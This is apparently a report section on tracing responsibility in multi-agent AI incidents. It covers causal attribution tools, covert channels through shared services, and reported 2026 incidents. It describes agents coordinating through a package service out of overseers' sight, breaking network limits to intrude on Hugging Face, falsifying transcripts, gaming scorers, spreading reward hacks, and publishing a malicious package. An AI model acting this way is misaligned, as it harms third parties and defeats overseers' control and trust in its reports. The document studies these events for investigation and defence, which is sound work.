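Audita stores the messages in a sealed log with signatures and hash chains, as described in the previous section. It sorts them into *certified* messages, which pass every check, *suspect* messages, which fail at least one, and *missing* messages, which other records mention but the log no longer contains. Only certified messages count as evidence.

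The investigator then states the outcome as a condition that a program can check, such as "a robot came within half a metre of a person". Audita follows the citations backwards from that event and collects every certified message that leads to it.

With the citations, the investigator doesn't have to guess which messages mattered, but they are declared links, which rest on the author's own account. Replay can show that a cited message made no difference, but the analysis would miss any message that influenced an agent and was never cited.

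Next, a *production gate* keeps only the commands whose committed effect took place and contributed to the state in which the outcome occurred. For example, it drops an order telling a robot to speed up if its motor was locked. This check requires evidence beyond the message log, which would look the same whether or not the motor was locked.

### How Audita grades a cause

Audita gives each remaining cause a grade between 0 and 1:

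ρ = 1 / (|X\*| + |W\*|)

X\* is a smallest set of actions, which can include failures to act, that would have had to be different to prevent the outcome. W\* is a set of other facts that the investigator must keep as they were for the test to work. The vertical bars mean the number of items in each set. The formula builds on a definition of causes by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and on a measure of responsibility that Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004.

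W\* matters when removing one cause would trigger another. Suppose a backup agent emails the account history only if the main agent doesn't. Removing the main agent's email wouldn't prevent the disclosure, because the backup would then send its own. The investigator therefore holds fixed the fact that the backup sent nothing, and under that condition removing the main agent's email does prevent the disclosure. X\* contains the main agent's email, W\* contains the backup's inaction, and the grade is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In all of Du and Chen's own scenarios, W\* is empty, so the grade is 1/|X\*|.

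Here are four accidents in which a robot hits a person:

| Case | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | One command sent the robot into the person's path | 1 |
| Two sufficient commands | Two planners each ordered an unsafe speed, and either order was enough | 1/2 for each planner |
| Overtaken command | A halt stopped one dangerous command, and a later command caused the accident | 0 for the stopped command, 1 for the later one |
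| Missing halt | A robot followed a standing command to move, and a supervisor never sent the halt that its duties required | 1 for the command, 1 for the missing halt |

With a single cause, removing the command prevents the accident. X\* has one item, so the grade is 1/1 = 1.

If two commands are each enough to cause the accident, removing only one doesn't prevent it. The investigator has to remove both, so X\* has two items and each planner gets 1/2. An investigator who removed one action at a time would find that neither planner had made a difference.

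The production gate drops the overtaken command before it reaches the formula, so the command's author gets a score of 0 for the accident, however dangerous the command was.

In the last case, Audita treats the missing halt as an event. Either cancelling the command to move or sending the halt would have prevented the accident. Each of these is an X\* with one item, so each gets 1.

The grades in the last case add up to 2. Grades need not add up to 1, because each one separately measures how much the outcome depended on one party, so an insurer can't treat a grade of 1/2 as half of the bill. A party that belongs to several causes gets the highest of its grades, so it can't reduce its responsibility by splitting one command into three messages.

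Before Audita reports a cause, it replays the incident with that cause changed and everything in W\* held fixed. If the risk of the outcome doesn't fall by at least a set amount, Audita doesn't report the cause. For exact results, the replays have to run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. On hosted models, Audita uses the sampling rule above.

### Duty, breach, causation and harm

The grade does not distinguish the supervisor who forgot the halt from the author of a perfectly proper command to move. Audita therefore reports four things separately, following the law of negligence:

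| Part | Question | The supervisor in the missing-halt case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | What was this party obliged to do? | Send a halt when a person enters |
| Breach | Did it fail to do so? | Yes, it sent no halt |
| Causation | Did the failure make a difference? | Yes, with a grade of 1 |
| Harm | What did the outcome cost? | The person's injuries |

Under Audita, a party is *culpable* only if it breached a duty and has a grade above zero. The author of the command to move also has a grade of 1 but breached no duty, so it was involved but not culpable. In the overtaken case, by contrast, the author of the stopped command breached a duty by ordering something dangerous, but the breach did not cause the accident. Audita also marks agents that only passed on someone else's instruction, since they can have a grade of 1 without introducing the error.

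Companies have to register the duties in advance, in a form that a program can check from an agent's own messages and those it received. For example, a solver's final answer must match the answer in its working.

### Attempts to frame an innocent agent

An attacker with a valid key can make an innocent agent a real cause of harm. Suppose the attacker's agent behaves normally unless it receives a message from the innocent agent, in which case it sends a dangerous command that cites that message. The accident would not have happened without the innocent agent's ordinary message. Replay confirms this, and the innocent agent gets a grade of 1. Better signatures would not help, because every message in the record is genuine.

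Du and Chen prove five theorems about what can and can't happen in such cases:

- **Groundedness.** An agent that followed its registered duties is never found culpable, whatever other agents do.
- **Blame-shifting.** If attackers raise such an agent's grade, a replay in which they follow a declared standard of normal behaviour can show that their conduct caused the increase.
- **Erased evidence.** Deleting records can't quietly clear a guilty party. It leaves gaps that Audita reports together with the names of the missing messages' authors.
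- **A limit on completeness.** If agents can make honest mistakes, no check of the record alone can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong answer that caused harm.
- **Framing the framers.** Attackers can't use the blame-shifting analysis to have a rule-following agent found culpable of framing someone.

When the record has gaps, Audita reports a range of grades. In the case with two sufficient commands, if someone deletes the second planner's command from the record, the first planner's range becomes 1/2 to 1, because the remaining evidence is compatible with that planner having acted alone but proves only the lower grade.

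These guarantees depend on three assumptions: investigators can rerun the system, agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a key. Du and Chen also tested what happens when agents coordinate outside the record. The groundedness theorem is also limited in practice, because an agent that ignored a duty would be cleared if the company had forgotten to register that duty.

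### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen first tested Audita on software agents that solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers each produced an answer, an aggregator combined the answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers inserted faults and measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, so a score of 0 is perfect.

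| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log | 0.589 |
| Replay with one action changed at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over different combinations | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, because the aggregator could have prevented the failure by doing its duty. A method that attributes each failure to a single agent can't describe these cases.

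The comparison favours Audita, however, because Du and Chen defined the correct grades with the same theory of causes and duties that Audita applies. When they removed the duties from Audita, its error rose to 0.408, the same as replay with one change. Audita's advantage on this test therefore came from its rules about duties rather than its grading formula. With the smallest of the three models tested, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita.

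The second test, CulpaBench, used more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents. In every type of incident, Audita's grades exactly matched those that a separate program had calculated from the same definitions. This confirms that Audita implements its theory correctly, but not that the theory is right. Du and Chen modelled the incidents on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those records contained two commands that were each sufficient to cause the accident, so that case comes from legal and philosophical writing.

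The results for language-model judges are useful even to readers who reject the theory. In 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, the judges named a culprit every time, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 incidents, the only fault was a supervisor's failure to send a halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the prompt listed the supervisor as a candidate. An investigator who uses such a judge should at least list in the prompt the people and agents who could have intervened, and should not treat a named culprit as evidence of a fault.

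Du and Chen also attacked the records. Forged entries had no effect on Audita's signed log, but in an unsigned copy they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. When attackers with valid keys used their own conduct to frame a victim, the victim's grade rose to 1 in all 600 incidents, but Audita never labeled the victim culpable.

### Computing time and other limits

The search for causes takes about twice as long with each additional action that might have contributed.

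| Possible contributing actions | Time for one incident |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 seconds |
| 8 | 0.92 seconds |
| 12 | 15 seconds |
| 14 | 62 seconds |

If the time keeps doubling, 20 actions would take a little over an hour and 24 would take almost 18 hours. An investigator can accept a wait of an hour, but a long run by several agents could easily involve more than 24 relevant actions. These times come from a simulated factory, and replays that call a large language model would take longer. Storage is a smaller problem, at about 118 kilobytes per incident.

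Audita needs an event with a definite time, so it can't handle harm that builds up gradually, such as a slow decline in the quality of customer records. Du and Chen have not tested it on physical robots or on systems in commercial use.

Its advantage also disappears without replay. The logs in Who&When can't be replayed, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version that only reads them. It identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3–51.1% for the same model using the usual ways of reading a log. A company that wants better attribution than a language model can provide therefore has to save the models, seeds and states before anything goes wrong.

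### When only the text survives

Sometimes there is no log. The partner in the email case may have only the email, and several agents may have written parts of it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes *implicit execution tracing*, which hides a statistical mark in each agent's writing.

Every agent has its own secret key. As the model chooses each *token*, a word or piece of a word, the key makes some choices slightly more likely than others. A reader wouldn't notice, but the small preferences add up over a longer passage. An auditor who holds all the keys calculates how well each key fits the text in a sliding window of 64 tokens. One agent's text probably ends and another's begins where the best-fitting key changes.

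In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent from the final text alone. Language models that tried to identify the agents without the marks got less than 33% right. The marks had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy on two sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems.

Nian, Cao and colleagues also tested whether the marks help identify the agent responsible for a failure, which is harder than identifying the author of a passage. They removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and analyzed the logs using three methods.

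| Logs | Right agent |
|---|---|
| Original logs with names, no marks | 35–54% |
| Names removed, no marks | 0–4% |
| Names removed, marks present | 22–24% |

The marks recovered a useful part of what was lost, but the result was still wrong in more than three-quarters of cases. Accuracy was also much lower than the 82–87% for authorship, because an auditor who knows who wrote each passage still has to decide which one caused the failure.

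The method works only if the agents' operators add the marks in advance, which requires control over how the model selects words. A company that uses a hosted model would probably need the provider's help. Editing also weakens the marks. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and heavier rewriting would lower it further. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who try to remove or forge the marks. In the email case, the marks might show which agent wrote a long account history, but a single disclosed number could be too short to trace.

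### Does being a cause make someone responsible?

Ann's request was a cause of the disclosure, because the agent would not have sent an email without it, but few people would hold her responsible for that reason alone. Moral responsibility also depends on what someone knew and intended, which a grade does not measure. A grade also leaves out the factors that legal responsibility can depend on, such as contracts, whether the harm was foreseeable, and rules that make a company liable without fault.

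Du and Chen accept this objection. They describe Audita's verdict as an input to human and legal judgement that does not apportion liability. They reply that a court or an insurer still needs to know what each party did and whether it mattered, and that keeping breach separate from causation stops anyone from treating involvement as guilt.

The reply works for the grades, but "culpable" is a stronger word, and whether it applies depends on the registered duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard for those duties, the findings about who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must always include the standard behind it. If the company writes the duties for its own agents, it has considerable influence over who gets blamed in an audit, so an outside auditor would need to examine the duties as well as the log.

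The parties in the record may not be the ones who should answer for the harm. An agent can't compensate a customer. Audita can grade a human supervisor only on that person's recorded messages or registered duties. An engineer who, months earlier, gave the email agent access to every account history might appear in neither. Nian and colleagues point out that authenticated delegation establishes who is permitted to act, but tracing who caused an outcome through several agents remains largely unsolved.

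Responsibility is even harder to assign for an honest mistake. If Ann, the agent and everyone else involved followed their duties but the model misjudged what the partner could see, Audita would report causes but no culpable party. The company would still have to decide what it owes the customer.

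## Shared tools and interacting agents: how separation fails

The cause of an outcome is harder to find when it lies in another agent's run. Companies often run many agents at once and have them share some services, because giving each agent its own copy of everything would be slow and expensive. One agent can then affect another without sending it a message, as with the shared package store mentioned earlier.

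### How separate sandboxes become connected

| Shared resource | How one agent's action can reach another agent |
|---|---|
| Cache | One agent's download leaves a copy, which the next agent receives |
| Package store | One agent uploads or changes a software package that another installs |
| Code repository | One agent saves a change that another builds on |
| Credential | One agent can open what another stored, or use up a limit that applies to both |

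Shared caches are an easily overlooked channel between agents because reading from a cache can also change it. If an agent requests a package that the cache doesn't have, the cache fetches it and keeps a copy. Another agent that can list the cache's contents can then see what the first one requested. Giving agents permission only to download packages may therefore also give them a way to leave information for one another.

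The number of possible connections grows quickly. If n agents can reach only one shared service, a network diagram contains n connections. But if every agent can read what the others leave there, the number of one-way paths between agents is

n(n − 1)

For two agents this is 2, and for 1,200 agents it is 1,438,800.

### Two complete traces that omit the cause

Suppose the email agent and a finance agent run in separate sandboxes but share the company's store of document templates. The finance team asks its agent to add account histories to a template called "customer summary". Later, the email agent uses that template to write to the partner and discloses a customer's account history.

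| Source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Finance agent's trace | 9:10: added account history to "customer summary", as requested |
| Email agent's trace | 14:00: loaded "customer summary", filled it in and sent it to the partner |
| Template store's log | 9:10: finance agent, run 88, wrote version 7. 14:00: email agent, run 212, read version 7 |

Both traces can be complete. The email agent's trace can contain the full text of the template, but it doesn't show that the template was different the day before. The finance agent's trace ends hours before the email. Recording either agent in more detail wouldn't help, because neither called the other and only the store's log connects them.

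If both agents used one account, the store's log would show that account writing version 7 and later reading it, which would look like one program using its own file.

Replay can also mislead the investigator. If someone has corrected the template since the incident, rerunning the email agent produces a harmless email, and the disclosure looks like a random mistake. If nobody has corrected it, the disclosure happens again, but no step in the email agent's run is clearly wrong. To test the cause, the investigator also has to restore the store and replace version 7 with version 6.

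### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had this problem with more than a thousand agents while running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. Each run had its own container, but the containers got software packages from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally so that the runs wouldn't have to contact the public internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many workloads used the same Artifactory credential by design.

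Agents had already turned the service into a message board during training. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and began leaving their own. The shared credential allowed this, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw.

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, explain that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could notice one another's downloads before any of them tried to communicate. On the board that agents used in July, any agent with the permissions needed to install a package could also leave a message.

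On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service. Agents got past the network boundary, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

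Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An auditor who checked a random sample of runs would mostly have found agents that never used the board.

### The missed warnings

According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first wrote a file to the service on April 20, eleven weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI's staff and monitoring systems detected related activity three times before July 8.

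| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym evaluation that used the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
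| July 5 | The service had failed under heavy agent traffic, and responders found unauthorised changes to it | OpenAI took the service offline, saved its storage and rebuilt it |

The June 27 finding should have changed the scope of the investigation. When runs share a message board, responders learn little about the others by stopping or clearing one, so they need to examine every run that used the board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the board or recognise its significance.

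When OpenAI rebuilt the service, it also removed the shared credential from new workloads. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were leaving messages in the rebuilt service. Removing the credential did not separate the agents, because they still shared the service.

Rebuilding the service also couldn't change what the models had learned, because their weights were a form of persistent state that outlasted every session. The research model behind the new board had been in training while agents were using the old board, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running that model and others derived from it.

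### How the two investigations connected

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an "autonomous agent framework" that worked through many short-lived sandboxes. The company had records of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had caused them.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, more detailed reconstruction by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups. Investigators recovered the actions from the agents' logs on an outside code sandbox and matched those logs with Hugging Face's own. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the investigators had to pick out the few successful steps from thousands of failed ones.

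OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the package service. Nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. On July 20, the two companies found three matches:

| Evidence | OpenAI's investigation | Hugging Face's investigation |
|---|---|---|
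| Credentials | Files saved from an outside account contained Hugging Face credentials | The company had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion |
| Hostname | The name belonged to OpenAI's package service | The same name appeared in the evidence |
| Outside account | Agents had used it to store files | The same account appeared in the evidence |

Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

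The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because two unrelated attackers can obtain the same credential. The hostname and the outside account made coincidence much less likely. Other companies can prepare for such comparisons by logging hostnames, account names and credential fingerprints. With fingerprints, two companies can check whether they have found the same credential without revealing it.

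The investigators disagreed about the agents' purpose. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the evaluation's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages and written reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The intrusion alone is compatible with either purpose. Written reasoning doesn't prove a motive either, but here it gave the investigators much more evidence.

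### Tracing messages between 1,200 agents

The agents had communicated through the package service, which stored their messages. Those messages were the best evidence of how the agents had influenced one another. OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1.2 million entries from the main board, most of them fragments of larger files, along with about 1,300 transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues had to identify who wrote the messages an agent read in order to explain its actions. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent, sometimes through several others. A complete transcript from one of these agents might contain only the last message in the chain from the coordinator.

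Agents chose their own names on the board, often based on their tasks, and this confused the investigators. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. An identity assigned by the harness would have prevented this mistake.

OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package service, but agents also exchanged some files through outside services. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages on the board. The investigators saw no attempt succeed, but could not rule out that some had. Some agents had also falsified parts of their transcripts, so the investigators could not fully rely on either the board or the transcripts to check the other.

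### Material left for a later run

On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation found material that earlier runs had left in the package service's cache and used it to regain administrator access. These agents ran on a different internal model from the one that had driven the intrusion, and they did not need to exchange messages with the earlier agents.

The trace of the later run could show that its agents found the material, but an investigator would need the service's records to learn which run left it there. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, warns that even a leftover upload credential can serve as shared memory between agents.

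An investigator also has to check whether anyone used what an agent left behind. OpenAI found that agents had replaced a trusted item in the cache, but found no evidence that another workload had downloaded or run the replacement. To rule this out with confidence, a company needs a complete log of downloads, because the trace of the agent that made the change can't show who used the item later.

### Influence that Audita can't record

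Audita, the attribution system from the previous section, assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. To test what happens when this assumption is false, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulation off the record. Audita then missed 0.157 of responsibility. But in 1,200 simulated cases, it never attributed too much responsibility to anyone.

In this test, missing messages led Audita to overlook causes but not to exaggerate those it found. Its findings that a party was involved are therefore more reliable than its findings that a party was not. Du and Chen accept this limit and say Audita can clear someone only on the recorded evidence. In the template example, if the store's log were missing, Audita could identify the email agent's message as a cause but would overlook the finance agent's change.

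A company can't use the 0.157 figure to correct its own results, because it is an average from one simulation. In a particular incident, the missing message may be the only one that matters. The company would also need to know how much coordination went unrecorded. In the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate at all, so a log of approved messages between them would have been empty.

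### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also influence one another through a channel their operators deliberately set up. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. In some experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record usually labelled a submission "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests.

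The table shows how often agents running on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated. The figures come from several experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
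| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Cheating could also begin without an example. In the first round, when the team record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that worked alone but received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

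The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. So a company can't assume its model will resist this influence just because a related model did.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The record did not label any submission as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one of the two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily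 on the task.

The network figures are weaker causal evidence than the experiments that varied only the record, because the agents' own choices after the planted cheat determined which of them had cheating neighbours. Seeing honest teammates fail could also encourage cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

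Comparing the agents' code might not reveal the influence. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own version of the cheat. An investigator would have to check whether the agent had opened a record that contained a cheat, and what label the cheat had at the time.

The influence could also carry over to another task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively, so most of the effect seems to have depended on the conversation history. An investigator who examined only the second task would miss the earlier example.

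These experiments are limited because about 80% of the agents used a single model, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating can spread than of how often it would start in a company's own systems.

### Assessing one agent alone

Suppose a company tests an agent alone and finds that it cheats on 7% of tasks. It then uses 16 copies as a team with a shared record. If the copies act independently in the first round, the probability that at least one cheats is

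1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%

If an automated check accepts that cheat, the other agents see it in the next round. At Vaid's 94% rate, almost all of them would then cheat too. The original 7% was correct for an agent working alone but would badly underestimate cheating in the team. The 69% is only an illustration, since real agents may not act independently and how often they cheat depends on the task.

An investigator can make the same mistake after an incident. If an agent cheated while working in a team, rerunning it alone would usually produce honest work, and the original cheating would look like a rare random fault. The rerun has to include the shared record as the agent saw it.

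Changing one thing at a time may also hide the effect. With both the acceptance labels and the sentence about acceptance, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat. That fell to 74 without the labels and 68 without the sentence. In a separate experiment with neither, 54 did. An investigator who removed only the labels might conclude that acceptance hardly mattered. Even with neither, more than half of the agents copied the cheat, which suggests that an example of working code was a strong influence by itself.

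The OpenAI incident raises the same problem for tests of what agents can do. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that similar agents probably could not have reached alone, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the others. In one such agent's trace, the experiment might look like a pointless mistake, because another agent benefited.

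Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. A company could run the same agent alone, with honest teammates, and with a teammate whose cheating has been accepted. These tests would cover only the kinds of influence the company thought to include, so it would also have to monitor the shared services its agents use in practice.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Does it separate the agents? | What it gives an investigator | Main cost |
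|---|---|---|---|
| Service instance per run | Yes, if the instances share no storage | A log that covers only one run | More computing and maintenance |
| Separate credentials | No | The run behind each request | Issuing and revoking many credentials |
| Partitioned cache | Yes, for cached items | A clear origin for each item | Repeated downloads and extra storage |
| Logging at the shared service | No | The link between one agent's write and another's read | Storage, review and more sensitive data |
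| Sanctioned channel | No, it connects them deliberately | A known place to look for messages | Errors can still spread through it |

**Service instance per run.** Giving each run its own package service closes the path between runs most directly, but the runs can no longer share downloads. Suppose 1,000 runs need the same 200 megabytes of packages. A shared cache downloads them once, while 1,000 empty caches download 200 gigabytes in total. The company can avoid most of these repeated downloads by starting each instance with the same read-only collection of approved packages. An agent that needs a package outside the collection then has to wait for someone to add it.

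OpenAI went further and removed Artifactory from the affected research environment. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach, and adding network limits outside each sandbox as well as within it. Without these limits, an agent that takes control of a supporting service may gain all of that service's connections.

**Separate credentials.** A separate credential for each run identifies which run wrote each item, as in the earlier comparison of two mail logs, but it doesn't prevent runs from reading each other's material. A company therefore also needs rules about what each credential can open, and the service has to enforce them. A credential broker like the one described earlier could issue thousands of short-lived credentials.

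**Partitioned caches.** A cache can keep a separate section for each run, so that an item one agent fetched never reaches another. This repeats downloads, but a company can reduce the repetition by sharing only packages that its staff have approved. It should load these in advance, because if the cache fetches them on request, an agent may infer from a fast reply that another agent has already asked for the same package. This would be a small covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

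**Logging at the shared service.** For each request, the service should record the run, the time, the item and its version or fingerprint, and whether the agent read or changed the item. Software can then raise an alert when one run reads something that another wrote. Agents that only install packages have little reason to write arbitrary files to a package service, so even a simple alert for such writes might have drawn attention to the activity on April 20. Like other audit logs, this log should be stored where the agents can't change it.

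The volume can be large. The part of OpenAI's cache with the main message board held about 20 million files and directories. Someone also has to act on the alerts. OpenAI's responders already knew about a message board on June 27.

Some agents have to cooperate, for example when one divides a task among several sub-agents. A sanctioned message tool can verify the sender, limit the recipients to agents on the same task and keep every message. Investigators then know where to look, and communication anywhere else becomes a warning sign. OpenAI trains its models to use such a tool and argues that communication between agents is not a problem in itself.

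However, OpenAI also believes training with this tool helped teach its models to improvise other channels when the tool was unavailable. It plans to train models to handle messages from unverified channels more safely, and to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to escalate an incident.

A sanctioned channel also needs rules about what it passes on. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and sending warnings before that label appears. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already labelled as accepted in the record. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record, after saving a copy for investigators, might help more, though Vaid has not tested this.

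## Finding consequences afterwards: reviews, investigations and outside auditors

Hugging Face independently noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. In several other incidents in 2026, the affected organisation noticed nothing, and the company that ran the agent found out only by searching its old transcripts.

### How a retrospective review works

A *retrospective review* is a search of past runs for harm that nobody reported at the time. It usually has five steps, and cases of harm can drop out at each one.

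| Step | What the reviewers do | How they can miss a case |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the runs | List the transcripts that could contain the problem | The list leaves some out |
| Search | Have a program or a model flag suspicious transcripts | The search looks for the wrong signs, or the agent's reasoning misleads the model |
| Check | Read the flagged transcripts | There are too many to read, or a reader dismisses a real case |
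| Compare | Look for the same event in network logs and the other organisation's records | Nobody logged it, or the logs have expired |
| Notify | Tell the affected organisation | Nobody reads the message |

The checking step can take a lot of work, and people make mistakes in it. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Axios, says that many of the incidents under review at OpenAI and Anthropic had caused no known harm. Some came from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

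### Anthropic's search for unnoticed incidents

Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for common problems and badly for rare ones. If a company samples 1% of its runs, it has a 1% chance of including an incident that happened in a single run. For an incident spread over four runs, the chance is

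1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and two days later Anthropic began a full review of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which the model Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, the reviewers found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

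Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began, and tried to notify the three organisations on July 27. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had detected the activity.

The review missed a fourth incident. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an *agentic search*, in which an AI agent decides where to look, and the search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator. The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the agent accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to quit, but a configuration error kept the session open. It then entered a third party's system and read someone's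 personal information.

Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and the logs of sub-agents. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for harmful actions.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but four cases are too few to measure what share of incidents such a search misses. Even if the four were a random sample of serious incidents, a search that detected only 47% of serious incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The first stage could also have missed any run that affected an outside system through a tool without leaving an address in the transcript.

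### How a configuration error made real effects look simulated

All four incidents happened in *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve secret information from a fictional organisation's computer. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the exercises. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one exercise, the fictional company also shared its name with a real website.

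In the most serious case, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The agent treated those systems as scripted parts of the exercise. Earlier, it had treated the date on the computers, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged.

A reviewer who reads such a transcript from the beginning starts with the same false premise as the agent. The prompt describes a simulation, the target is fictional, and the agent keeps calling its surroundings simulated. The evidence that the systems were real is in the tool results. Anthropic showed each of these results on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions.

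This suggests that reviewers should have a model assess tool results separately from the prompt and the agent's reasoning. A test of Anthropic's monitoring supports this. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning after a run would have missed the PyPI incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the run as having no real consequences. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action during a run, reliably detected the behaviour.

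Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said about its own beliefs. By then, its researchers had restarted the PyPI run from selected points with edited evidence, a form of the replay described earlier.

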